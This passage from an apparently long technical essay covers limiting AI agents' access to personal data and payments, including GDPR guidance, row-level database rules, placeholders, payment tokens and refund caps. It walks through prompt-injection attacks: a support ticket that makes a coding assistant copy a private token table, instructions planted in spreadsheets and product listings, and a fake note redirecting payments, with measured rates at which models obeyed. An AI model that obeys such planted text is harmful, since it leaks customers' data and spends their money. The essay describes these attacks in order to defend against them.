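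Accessibility is probably the most important of these for agents. If the support agent's key opens every customer's record, the agent has access to all of them even if it only looks up one at a time, and the shop would have trouble explaining why that access was necessary. Article 32 requires security that fits the risk, and its examples include encryption, regular testing and pseudonymization, which means replacing names and other identifiers with substitutes. Article 5 also makes the company responsible for demonstrating compliance, which would be hard without a record of what the agent read. None of these articles forbids agents from reading personal data or requires a vault.

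In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organizations not to give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". Some of the people it consulted wanted agents to have wide access from the start, since more context helps an agent work better. Others suggested widening access gradually, once the system had proved itself. The ICO itself says the organization needs a justifiable reason for whatever the agent accesses, a requirement it compares to least privilege.

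AEPD applies minimization to each step of a task. An agent that answers email needs the recipient's name to send the reply but not to check its grammar, and it has no reason to analyze the text when sending it. Few companies are likely to divide an agent's work that finely. A simpler option for the shop is to have each tool return only the fields needed for its task.

In the US, HIPAA has a similar rule for health records, called "minimum necessary". Hospitals, insurers and their contractors must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request only the health information that the purpose requires. They must also identify which groups of staff need which kinds of information. By the same logic, an agent that sends bills would get billing codes and insurance details but not a doctor's notes. The rule doesn't apply when a doctor or hospital requests records to treat the patient, so it puts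 far fewer limits on an agent that helps with treatment.

### Four tools for the shop's support agent

So far the shop's agent has had one Python tool and one database key. Suppose the developer replaces them with four narrower tools.

| Tool | Data class | Credential | Scope | Approval | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product catalog | Harmless | A read-only key, which may stay in the sandbox | All products | None | Full requests and results |
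| Order status | Personal | A key in the vault that can only read orders | Status and delivery date of the logged-in customer's orders | None | Customer, order number and time |
| Customer profile | Personal, sometimes sensitive | A separate key in the vault | A fixed list of fields from the logged-in customer's profile | The customer logs in again before the first lookup | Customer, time and names of the fields, without their contents |
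| Account deletion | Personal, and hard to undo | A key that can only start a deletion, which the vault releases after approval | The logged-in customer's account | The customer confirms on a separate page | Customer, time, confirmation and result, in a log the agent can't change |

The order status tool leaves out the delivery address, which customers already know. If a bug in the gateway showed order 4418 to the wrong person, that person would learn only that a parcel left on Tuesday.

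The second login before a profile lookup guards against somebody else using the customer's session, for instance on a borrowed phone. Requiring it for order status would be excessive, and customers would soon find the agent more trouble than the website.

AEPD lists permanent deletion, along with payments and sending messages, among the irreversible actions that should need a person's approval. For the shop's deletion tool, the gateway must write the confirmation page from the call it is about to make. If the model wrote the page, the planted kettle review could make the model describe the deletion as a change to newsletter settings. But the shop can't make deletion too difficult, because the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased.

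In the logging column, the catalog has the fullest logs because logging the full results of profile lookups would create a second copy of the customers' profiles. More people might have access to that copy than to the database. AEPD recommends that logs contain only what the company needs for tracing and security, and that they expire. The session history needs an expiry date too, because it contains the profile fields that the gateway's log leaves out.

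### When the results of two tools are joined

The table classifies each tool by itself, which can understate the risk when an agent has several. Suppose the developer extends the order status tool to return product numbers, so that customers can tell their parcels apart. A product number looks harmless, and the catalog is public.

| Source | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| Website login | The customer is Maria Keller |
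| Order status | Her order 4417 contains product 88 |
| Product catalog | Product 88 is a blood glucose meter |

Together these suggest that Keller, or someone she shops for, has diabetes. Under the GDPR, data that reveals someone's health status is health data, and Article 9 prohibits processing it unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. One glucose meter may not reveal anything, since it could be a present, but a year of monthly orders for test strips would be harder to explain any other way.

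The agent can join the data without anyone at the shop deciding that it should. If Keller asks whether the shop sells anything that goes with her last order, the agent has to use both tools to answer. The ICO warns that agents may infer sensitive data in this way even when they are used for a purpose that doesn't involve any. The organization then needs a legal basis for using the inference, or has to restrict the agent's ability to make it.

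An attacker can also deliberately ask an agent many innocent questions and piece together something confidential from the answers, such as staff schedules or the layout of internal systems. AEPD calls this "model leakage" and suggests monitoring for suspicious patterns across queries. That seems hard to do well, because each question is normal and a curious customer may ask just as many.

It would be easier for the shop to have the gateway send the product names straight to the customer's screen, without passing them through the model, or to have the developer drop the product numbers again. If the agent really needs both tools, the shop should treat the agent as one that handles health data, however each tool is listed in the table.

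### Placeholders in place of personal details

A company can also let an agent move personal details without showing them to the model. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) describes a way to do this, though the design is mainly meant to save money. Suppose an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from Google Drive to Salesforce, a service for customer records. With ordinary tool calls, the model must read the whole transcript and write it out again. In Anthropic's design, the model writes a script that calls both tools, and the transcript passes between them without entering the model's context. The model sees only what the script prints or returns.

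This protects personal details only if the script doesn't print them. One of Anthropic's examples filters a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows for pending orders and prints the first five for review. Real orders would probably include names and addresses, so five customers' details would enter the context. Keys enter it in much the same way when a skill's author forgets to remove a print statement.

For more sensitive work, Anthropic adds placeholders. Its example is a script that copies customers' contact details from a Google spreadsheet to Salesforce. The table shows what happens to one row, using invented details.

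| Stage | Record ID | Name | Email | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the spreadsheet | 00Q17 | Maria Keller | maria@example.com | 555-0142 |
| What the model sees if the script prints the row | 00Q17 | NAME_1 | EMAIL_1 | PHONE_1 |
| In Salesforce afterward | 00Q17 | Maria Keller | maria@example.com | 555-0142 |

When the spreadsheet arrives, the MCP client replaces each name, email address and phone number with a placeholder and stores the value it stands for. The script then calls Salesforce's update tool for record 00Q17 with EMAIL_1 as the email address. The client looks up the placeholder and sends Salesforce the real address. At the end, the script prints the number of records it updated.

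Docker does much the same with keys, and both designs have the same weakness. Suppose someone plants an instruction in the spreadsheet for the agent to email the first row to an outside address. The script passes EMAIL_1 to a mail tool, the client restores the real address because this is another tool call, and the attacker receives it. Anthropic says developers can set fixed rules on where data may flow. A rule that restores these placeholders only in calls to Salesforce would stop this attack. Without such rules, placeholders protect much better against accidental leaks than against attacks.

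Placeholders also make some work impossible. A script that has only PHONE_1 can't check whether the number is missing a digit. The client also has to recognize personal details before replacing them, which is easy in a column headed "Email" but difficult in free text. Anthropic doesn't explain how the client would do this or give figures on how many details it would miss.

Suppose Keller's row also has a notes column that reads, "Owns the only bakery on the island. Has chemotherapy on Thursdays, so call on Fridays." The client could replace every name and number in the spreadsheet but leave this note unchanged. Anyone who knows the island could then work out who she is and learn that she is ill. The record ID also stays in the row, so anyone with Salesforce access could look her up.

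The GDPR's duties still apply to the shop's data after the client has inserted placeholders, because the shop can identify each customer. The data is pseudonymized but still personal. The proposal now before the European Parliament would clarify when such data stops being personal for a particular recipient. That could matter for a company that provides the model and never receives the list of placeholders. It shouldn't affect Keller's note, which identifies her without the list.

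### Row-level rules and the Supabase demonstration

A database can itself limit which rows each user can reach. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, a developer sets these limits by attaching a rule to a table. Supabase's *Row Level Security*, a guide from a company that hosts such databases, compares the rule to an extra condition on every query. If the shop's rule is that customers see only orders with their own customer number, a script that runs under a customer's login and requests all orders gets only that customer's. If it requests order 4418, which belongs to someone else, it gets an empty result. The rule applies to any query the model writes, as long as the customer's identity comes from the login and not from the model.

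The database also has permissions for whole tables, which determine whether a user may read or change a table at all. Developers need both these permissions and row rules. On older Supabase projects, each new table starts with full permissions, even for visitors who haven't logged in, and adding row rules doesn't remove them. Views, which are saved queries that behave like tables, ignore the row rules by default, so a developer could write careful rules for the orders table and then expose every order through a view of recent sales.

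Supabase also has a role called service_role, which ignores all row rules and is meant for trusted programs on a company's own servers. In July 2025, the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack through an agent with this role. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the attack, which used Cursor, a coding assistant, with Supabase's MCP server.

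1. The attacker files a support ticket. It contains instructions for the assistant to read a private table named integration_tokens and add the contents to the ticket.
2. A developer asks the assistant to list the latest tickets.
3. The assistant reads the ticket, follows the instructions and copies the private table into a new message.
4. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the message.

Supabase disputed part of this account. Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that the company's MCP server doesn't "bypass" row rules, which remain fully enforced, but that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. This is correct only in the narrow sense that the rules were switched on. According to Supabase's own documentation, they don't apply to service_role, so they didn't restrict the agent.

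Row rules would also have been an awkward fix, because the developer had a good reason to read every customer's tickets. A rule that hid other people's rows would have made the assistant useless for the task. But the task didn't require the private table, so the agent could have used a database account with permission to read only the support tables. The database would then have refused the planted request with an error. The private table's name suggests that it held credentials for other services. Moving the agent's own key to a vault wouldn't have protected those credentials, because the agent fetched them as ordinary data.

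Willison points out that a read-only setting would have removed the attacker's way of getting the data out, since the assistant couldn't have written to the ticket. Supabase recommends this setting as the default and enforces it by running queries as a database user that can't write, but it still considers prompt injection its main concern in read-only mode. Whether read-only mode is enough depends on who receives the agent's answer. In the demonstration, only the developer would have seen the private table, unless the assistant had another tool that could send data out. The shop's support agent answers whoever asks, so an attacker can get data from it without writing to the database.

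Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in warnings against following any instructions inside them, and had experimented with models that look for dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Its main advice now is never to connect an agent directly to live data, and to use a development copy or anonymized data instead. That is good advice for someone building an app, although Supabase concedes that many people who build apps with AI work directly on the live database. The shop can't follow this advice because its customers ask about real orders. As of September 2025, Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data through its MCP server.

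### Sorting calls by risk, and the trouble with approvals

Some companies have built risk levels into the proxy that adds the credential. Waveguide sells an agent that runs advertising campaigns and answers sales inquiries. Its *Why the model never holds a credential* (2026) describes a proxy that refuses any request outside a list of permitted paths. The proxy then assigns the call to one of four tiers, T0 to T3, and checks whether it needs an approval. It adds the credential only after these steps, and it logs the call.

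Waveguide's post doesn't define the tiers, so it isn't clear whether reading a whole mailbox ranks above sending one routine reply. The company says of its design, "There is nothing in the sandbox to leak." This is true of credentials, but an agent that answers sales inquiries has to read what people wrote and could leak it if hijacked.

Cloudflare's Agent Lee, an assistant for managing Cloudflare accounts, sorts calls only by whether they read or write. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Credentialed proxy sandbox*, which summarizes a Cloudflare post, the proxy lets reads through and holds writes until the user approves them. This suits Agent Lee fairly well, because users mostly read data about their own accounts. In the shop, the same rule would let the agent read customer profiles freely but require approval to add a kettle to a basket. The proxy also has to identify writes from the form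 of the request, so it can miss a call that looks like a read but starts a function that changes data.

Manual approval is less effective when people don't pay attention to what they approve. Supabase recommends that developers keep it on for every tool call, but also warns of user fatigue, adding that "it will happen". A person can also approve a call without seeing all of it, if the dangerous part is off the edge of the screen. AEPD describes a related problem, automation bias, in which people trust the system's suggestion and stop checking it.

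Suppose the shop has 400 chats a day with five tool calls in each, and an employee has to approve every call. At ten seconds per call, the 2,000 approvals would take more than five and a half hours. The employee also couldn't do the job properly, because a request to look up order 4418 looks the same whether or not the order belongs to the person asking. The gateway can compare two customer numbers far more reliably than a tired employee can.

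If only deletions need approval, there may be five or six approvals a day, and the customer decides each one. This fits most of what AEPD expects of a reviewer, who should have the authority to refuse and enough information and time for each decision. The customer knows whether they asked to close the account. AEPD also warns companies not to blame the reviewer for faults in the design, so the shop shouldn't rely on one click alone for protection.

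AEPD suggests that two people check each decision that greatly affects people's rights. The shop could get a similar benefit with less work by suspending the account at once, telling the customer by email and erasing the data a week later. A customer who clicked "confirm" without reading would then have a week to get the account back.

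## Payments: a limited payment token in place of the card number

The shop can wait a week before it erases an account, but customers expect a payment to go through in seconds. Payment companies therefore limit the possible damage beforehand by issuing payment tokens, which replace the card number and work only under set limits, such as one seller, a maximum amount and an hour's use. An agent with such a token doesn't need the card number, and if someone hijacks the agent, the token can't be used to spend more than its limit, though the agent can still spend that amount on the wrong thing.

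### Which systems the card rules cover

The PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body, writes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which businesses that accept cards agree by contract to follow. Version 4.0.1 dates from June 2024 and was still in use in July 2026, when Malone (2026) announced a new guide to it in *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*. The council had asked for comments on this version in June 2026, so a revision may follow.

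A system is "in scope" if the payment card security rules apply to it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2022) includes the systems, people and processes that store, process or transmit card data, and any system with unrestricted connectivity to those systems, even if no card number reaches it. Palgon and McAloon (2025), in *Appropriate PCI Management Scoping Under Version 4.0.1*, add anything that could affect the security of card data, and note that management has to define and document the scope.

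Suppose Maria Keller's payment fails, and she types her card number into the shop's support chat. That one card number can bring most of an agent's systems into scope.

| System | How it gets the number | Why the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Chat server and harness | Keller sends it in a message | They transmit it |
| Model provider | The harness sends the conversation with each call | It processes the number |
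| Session history | The harness saves every message | It stores the number |
| Monitoring company | The shop sends it copies of the logs | It stores the number |
| Sandbox | The model writes the number into a script | It processes the number |

A business may transmit or process a card's three-digit security code to make a payment but may not store it afterward. If Keller also types the code and the harness saves it, the shop has broken this rule as well as widened its scope.

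The shop would have trouble securing all five systems to the standard, since two of them belong to other companies. Keeping card numbers out of them is easier. Card numbers contain a check digit, so software can recognize them more reliably than names, and the chat page can block a message with a card number before it leaves Keller's browser. The page can then show her a form from the shop's payment company that sends the number directly to that company.

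With tokenization, the payment company keeps the card number and gives the shop a token instead. A token in a log doesn't by itself bring the log into scope, as long as nobody with access to the log can exchange the token for the number. A company can also reduce its scope by separating its payment systems from the rest of its network. But according to the standard's text, as copied by WithPCI, the value of this separation varies greatly with how the company sets it up. An agent with tools on both sides would probably weaken the separation.

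Even with tokens, some agents remain within the scope of PCI DSS, the card security standard. According to *PCI DSS v4.0.1*, a guide from the consulting firm Crowe, the standard's list of system components now includes source code repositories. A coding agent that edits the shop's checkout page may never see a card number, but it could add a line of code that copies every number customers type. The shop should assume the rules cover this agent.

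### The PCI council's advice on AI

Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, points out that version 4.0.1 of the PCI Data Security Standard doesn't mention AI agents. The PCI Security Standards Council has since published separate advice, *AI Principles*, which tells companies not to trust AI systems with important secrets or unprotected card data, and suggests payment tokens or single-use card numbers instead. It also suggests limiting how much can be spent with them in total, how often they can be used, which sellers can accept them and how long they last.

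The council describes these limits as beyond the scope of its requirements. PCI DSS protects card data but does not control purchases, so a company could comply fully and still give its agent a token with no spending limit.

Under the same advice, companies should log enough to audit an agent's prompts and reasoning where possible. These logs are much safer once the shop blocks card numbers from the chat.

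### One purchase with Stripe's shared payment token

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) is an open standard for purchases by agents. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* says that Stripe, a payment company, built the standard with OpenAI and Meta. That document and Lumar's *ACP*, a status page checked on November 17, both give April 17, 2026 as the latest version. Lumar also reports that OpenAI ended Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature that used ACP, in March 2026 after about five months. Only about 30 merchants went live, so ACP has had little testing in real shops.

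Suppose Keller asks an AI company's shopping assistant to buy a kettle from the shop. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol and Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the purchase works roughly as follows.

1. The assistant opens a checkout session with the shop and adds the kettle. The shop returns the cart with the total, which is $80 including delivery.
2. Keller enters her card in the AI company's payment form, and Stripe stores it in that company's account.
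3. The AI company's software asks Stripe for a shared payment token for this card. It names the shop as the seller and sets a maximum of $80 and an expiry time one hour away.
4. The assistant completes the checkout by sending the token to the shop.
5. The shop asks Stripe to charge $80 using the token. Stripe checks the limits and charges the card.
6. Stripe tells both companies that the shop has used the token, and the shop sends the kettle.

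| Party | What it has | What it decides or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The cart, and at most the token | Which goods go into the cart |
| AI company's payment software | The card number when Keller enters it, then a reference to the stored card | The token's seller, amount and expiry |
| Stripe | The card number and the token | Whether a charge is within the limits |
| Shop | The token, the card's brand and its last four digits | The price, and whether to accept the order |

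According to *Shared Payment Tokens*, a guide from the billing company Lago, a payment fails if its token is invalid, expired or used up. The shop may also receive Stripe's estimate of the risk that the card is stolen.

According to Stripe's documentation, "the agent" creates the token and sets its limits. Here "the agent" must mean the AI company's ordinary software, because if the model could choose the amount, a hijacked model could set it to $5,000. The software should take the seller and the total from the checkout that Keller approved.

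The developer also has to set enough limits on the token. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* requires a currency and a maximum amount but makes the expiry time optional. The token in its example lasts 24 hours. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* is stricter. It requires an expiry time, a merchant and a checkout session, and permits only one-time use.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol's sample request for a token contains a full card number and security code, so whoever sends it handles both. The protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the returned token as outside PCI scope, but this doesn't exempt the company that collected the card from PCI requirements. Under this specification, only payment companies and merchants in the PCI category with the strictest checks may connect to OpenAI directly. Others have to go through a payment company such as Stripe.

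Stripe issues a new credential with fewer permissions, much as CapSeal does, whereas Anthropic's and Corvic's vaults do not. A shared payment token is also less useful to a thief than an ordinary access token, because only the named seller can charge it. Stripe's *Adds the Orchestrated Commerce Agreements API* (2026) describes agreements between the businesses that establish permission to issue and process these tokens. These agreements should make it harder for an attacker to pose as a new seller.

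### What an $80 limit blocks

The table covers a case in which someone hijacks the assistant after Stripe has issued the token. In this case, the token is good for one purchase of up to $80 at the shop and expires after an hour.

| What the agent tries to buy | Result |
|---|---|
| A $500 television from another seller | Blocked, because the seller and the amount are wrong |
| An $80 speaker from another seller | Blocked, because the seller is wrong |
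| A $500 coffee machine from the shop | Blocked, because the amount is too high |
| A second $80 kettle from the shop | Blocked, because the shop has already used the token |
| The $80 kettle, two hours later | Blocked, because the token has expired |
| An $80 toaster from the shop instead of the kettle | Goes through |

With a card number and a $5,000 credit limit, the agent could probably have bought everything in the table. The token reduces Keller's maximum loss from $5,000 to $80.

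Stripe can't block the toaster purchase because it doesn't know what Keller asked for. Tying the token to a checkout session helps only if the cart was right when the AI company requested the token. If planted text had already made the assistant choose the toaster, the token would authorize that purchase.

A limit above the purchase total also lets a dishonest seller overcharge. If the kettle cost $60 and the token allowed $80, the seller could take the extra $20. Stripe therefore has the AI company set the maximum to the exact total.

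The limit also applies to each token separately, so a hijacked assistant that can get the AI company's software to request ten tokens can spend $800. The AI company also needs to limit how much can be spent with each customer's tokens in a day, and has to track that total outside the model.

### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) keeps a signed record of what the buyer authorized. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026. That month the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, began work on a common standard for agent payments. The work is based partly on AP2 and partly on a Mastercard design.

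AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two kinds of signed records, called mandates. The checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy particular goods, and the payment mandate shows the payment side that the agent may pay for them. Changing even one character of a mandate makes its digital signature invalid.

If Keller is present, the shop signs the cart before she sees it. She views it on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model is allowed to control, and approves both mandates. Each mandate contains a hash of the signed cart, a short fingerprint computed from the cart's text. If the agent replaces the kettle with a toaster after she approves, the fingerprints no longer match and the purchase fails. This protects against the swap better than a spending limit does, provided that Keller reads the screen. AP2's specification acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout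 can often provide the same protection, because she is there to approve the final cart anyway.

Mandates are more useful when the buyer is away. Keller can sign "open" mandates that set conditions, such as a kettle for up to $80 before Friday. When the agent finds one, it signs the final mandates with its own key, and the shop and the payment companies check them against her conditions. AP2 requires them to run these checks in ordinary code, even if they use a language model for other work.

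A valid mandate proves that someone with the right key approved this exact text, but not that Keller understood it or that the agent chose the kettle for her benefit.

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested this weakness on a shopping agent they built with an earlier version of AP2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent had to find outdoor basketball shoes, and in ten ordinary trials it never put an irrelevant product first. The researchers then hid an instruction in one product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and all the resulting mandates were valid. In six of those trials, the choice clearly contradicted the buyer's wishes, such as a preferred brand.

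They also posed as a user and asked the agent for other people's stored data. It revealed some in two of ten trials, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from a few percent to more than half. The study shows that planted text can steer an agent's choice. It doesn't show how often buyers would lose money, because the data was invented and a buyer would still have had to approve the shoes.

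A second study, *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), covers purchases made while the buyer is away. It lists 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2, rates eight of them high, and demonstrates attacks that cover all eight. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues found no complete public AP2 system to test, so they built their own.

In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50.

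1. The agent's developer has loosened the prompt of a second agent that compares mandates with the user's request. It now accepts a higher limit if the circumstances seem to justify one.
2. A dishonest merchant writes in its catalog that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of room.
3. The merchant's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and leaves out the payee, so the draft mandate doesn't restrict who may receive the money.
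4. The second agent raises no objection. The user sees the $80 limit, described as room for checkout costs, and signs.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the camera, and the agent signs the final mandates.

The user has lost $30 even though every signature is valid. The attack needs a weakened prompt, a dishonest merchant and a careless user, so it may not be common. But its first step shows the risk of setting the $50 limit only in an instruction to a model, because another piece of text got the model to ignore it. Aviv and colleagues recommend enforcing the limit with fixed rules outside the model. The trusted surface should also reject a maximum above what the user asked for.

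Some payment systems don't fix the recipient. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) planted a false "compliance note" in a marketplace listing that told agents to send payments to an attacker's account. In 1,440 trials with eight models, three cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral followed the note at least 99% of the time. GPT-4o followed it 68% of the time, and two Claude models and Gemini Pro never did. These models are old, and current ones may well do better. With a token that names the seller, though, the result wouldn't depend on the model.

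### A cap on the shop's refund tool

An agent can also lose money for a company that hasn't given it a card. In December 2025, the security company Tenable demonstrated this with a travel-booking agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* reports that a simple planted instruction made the agent reveal several customers' records, including card details, and let someone book a free trip. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* adds that the customers were invented and that the attack changed the trip's price to $0. Tokens would have kept the card numbers out of the records but wouldn't have prevented the price change.

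Suppose the shop gives its support agent a refund tool. The agent supplies an order number and an amount, and the gateway sends the payment company a request to refund the original card. A customer who talks the agent into a false refund gets free goods, even though the tool never shows a card number. A company that sorted its tools only by the data they reveal might class this one as harmless.

The shop can cap each refund at $50 and allow 20 a day. It can then lose at most $1,000 a day through the tool, or $30,000 if nobody notices for 30 days, so the gateway should also alert an employee when the day's refunds reach 20. The gateway should refuse to refund more than the customer paid for the order, or someone who bought a $10 mug could get $50 back.

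If the shop only wrote these limits in the agent's instructions, an attacker could persuade the model to ignore them, as the merchant did in the camera demonstration. The limits would fail even without an attack, because the model in one chat has no record of the refunds in the others. If each of the shop's 400 daily chats kept its own count of 20, the daily maximum would be $400,000. The gateway can keep one count for the whole shop.

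The payment key also has to stay out of the sandbox, or a script could request a $900 refund directly and avoid both caps.

Two copies of the gateway can exceed the refund limit if they check the count at the same time. Suppose the shop has made 19 refunds today and each copy receives a new request. Each reads a count of 19, which leaves room for one more refund, and pays. The shop has now made 21 refunds and could lose $1,050. Louck tested payment software for this kind of error and found that it never occurred with a single copy. Two copies running at once spent the same money twice in 30% of trials when the gap between checking and recording was a tenth of a millisecond, and in 57% when it was two milliseconds. When Louck timed the requests to coincide, it happened in every trial.

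To prevent this, the gateway has to check the count and add to it in one indivisible step before it sends the refund. If the refund definitely fails, the gateway can subtract one again. If the connection drops and the result is unclear, a retry could pay the customer twice. In ACP, the sender gives each token request a unique key so that the receiver can recognize a repeat. The same method would work for refunds.

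Because of the caps, an honest customer with a broken $80 kettle has to wait for an employee, as does the 21st customer to ask for a refund on a busy day. An attacker could also use up all 20 refunds in the morning just to cause trouble. The shop could reduce this risk by allowing each customer only one automatic refund a month.

### Who bears the loss

If the support agent pays out false refunds, the shop loses the money, because both the agent and the money are its own. It could try to recover the money from the customer who lied, but for $50 it probably won't.

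It is less clear who pays when Keller's shopping assistant buys the toaster. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), from a payments news site, says that the agent can't be held responsible under existing US law. Keller, the AI company, the shop and the bank are left as the parties who could be responsible. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question of who is liable to consumers "wide open".

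US law generally limits a credit card holder's loss to $50 if somebody uses the card without authority. This rule would clearly protect Keller if a thief copied her card number. But she authorized the assistant to use her card, though for something else. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) distinguishes authority to spend from authority to judge. On that view, Keller's permission to spend $80 wouldn't by itself make her responsible for a bad choice. A bank could reasonably answer that she was using the assistant to choose for her.

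The bank may also see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes. Speakers at a banking conference in November discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated. A shared payment token helps a little because it records a seller and a maximum amount, but the toaster purchase would match both.

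AP2's mandates would give the bank more evidence. If Keller signed a mandate for a kettle and the shop charged her for a toaster, the records would show the shop's mistake. But if she approved a cart with a toaster in it, the records would count against her, even if planted text had led the agent to add it. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that AP2 can show what information each party received but does not help with an unapproved purchase. AP2's specification leaves dispute handling to others.

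In practice, the shop will often have to deal with the complaint first. Under ACP, the shop remains the merchant of record, the business that officially makes the sale, and OpenAI states in its specification that it is not. If Keller disputes the charge, her bank will normally raise the dispute with the shop through the shop's payment company. The shop might take the toaster back, refund her and lose only the delivery costs. It would have more reason to fight a dispute over a $900 order, and a signed mandate would then be useful.

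Flaws in a payment system can also harm the buyer or the seller. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes five practical attacks on x402, an open standard for payments over the internet. Some let a buyer get a service without paying, and others leave a paying buyer without the service. A mandate that correctly records the buyer's wishes wouldn't settle either dispute, because the question would be whether the payment or the service arrived.
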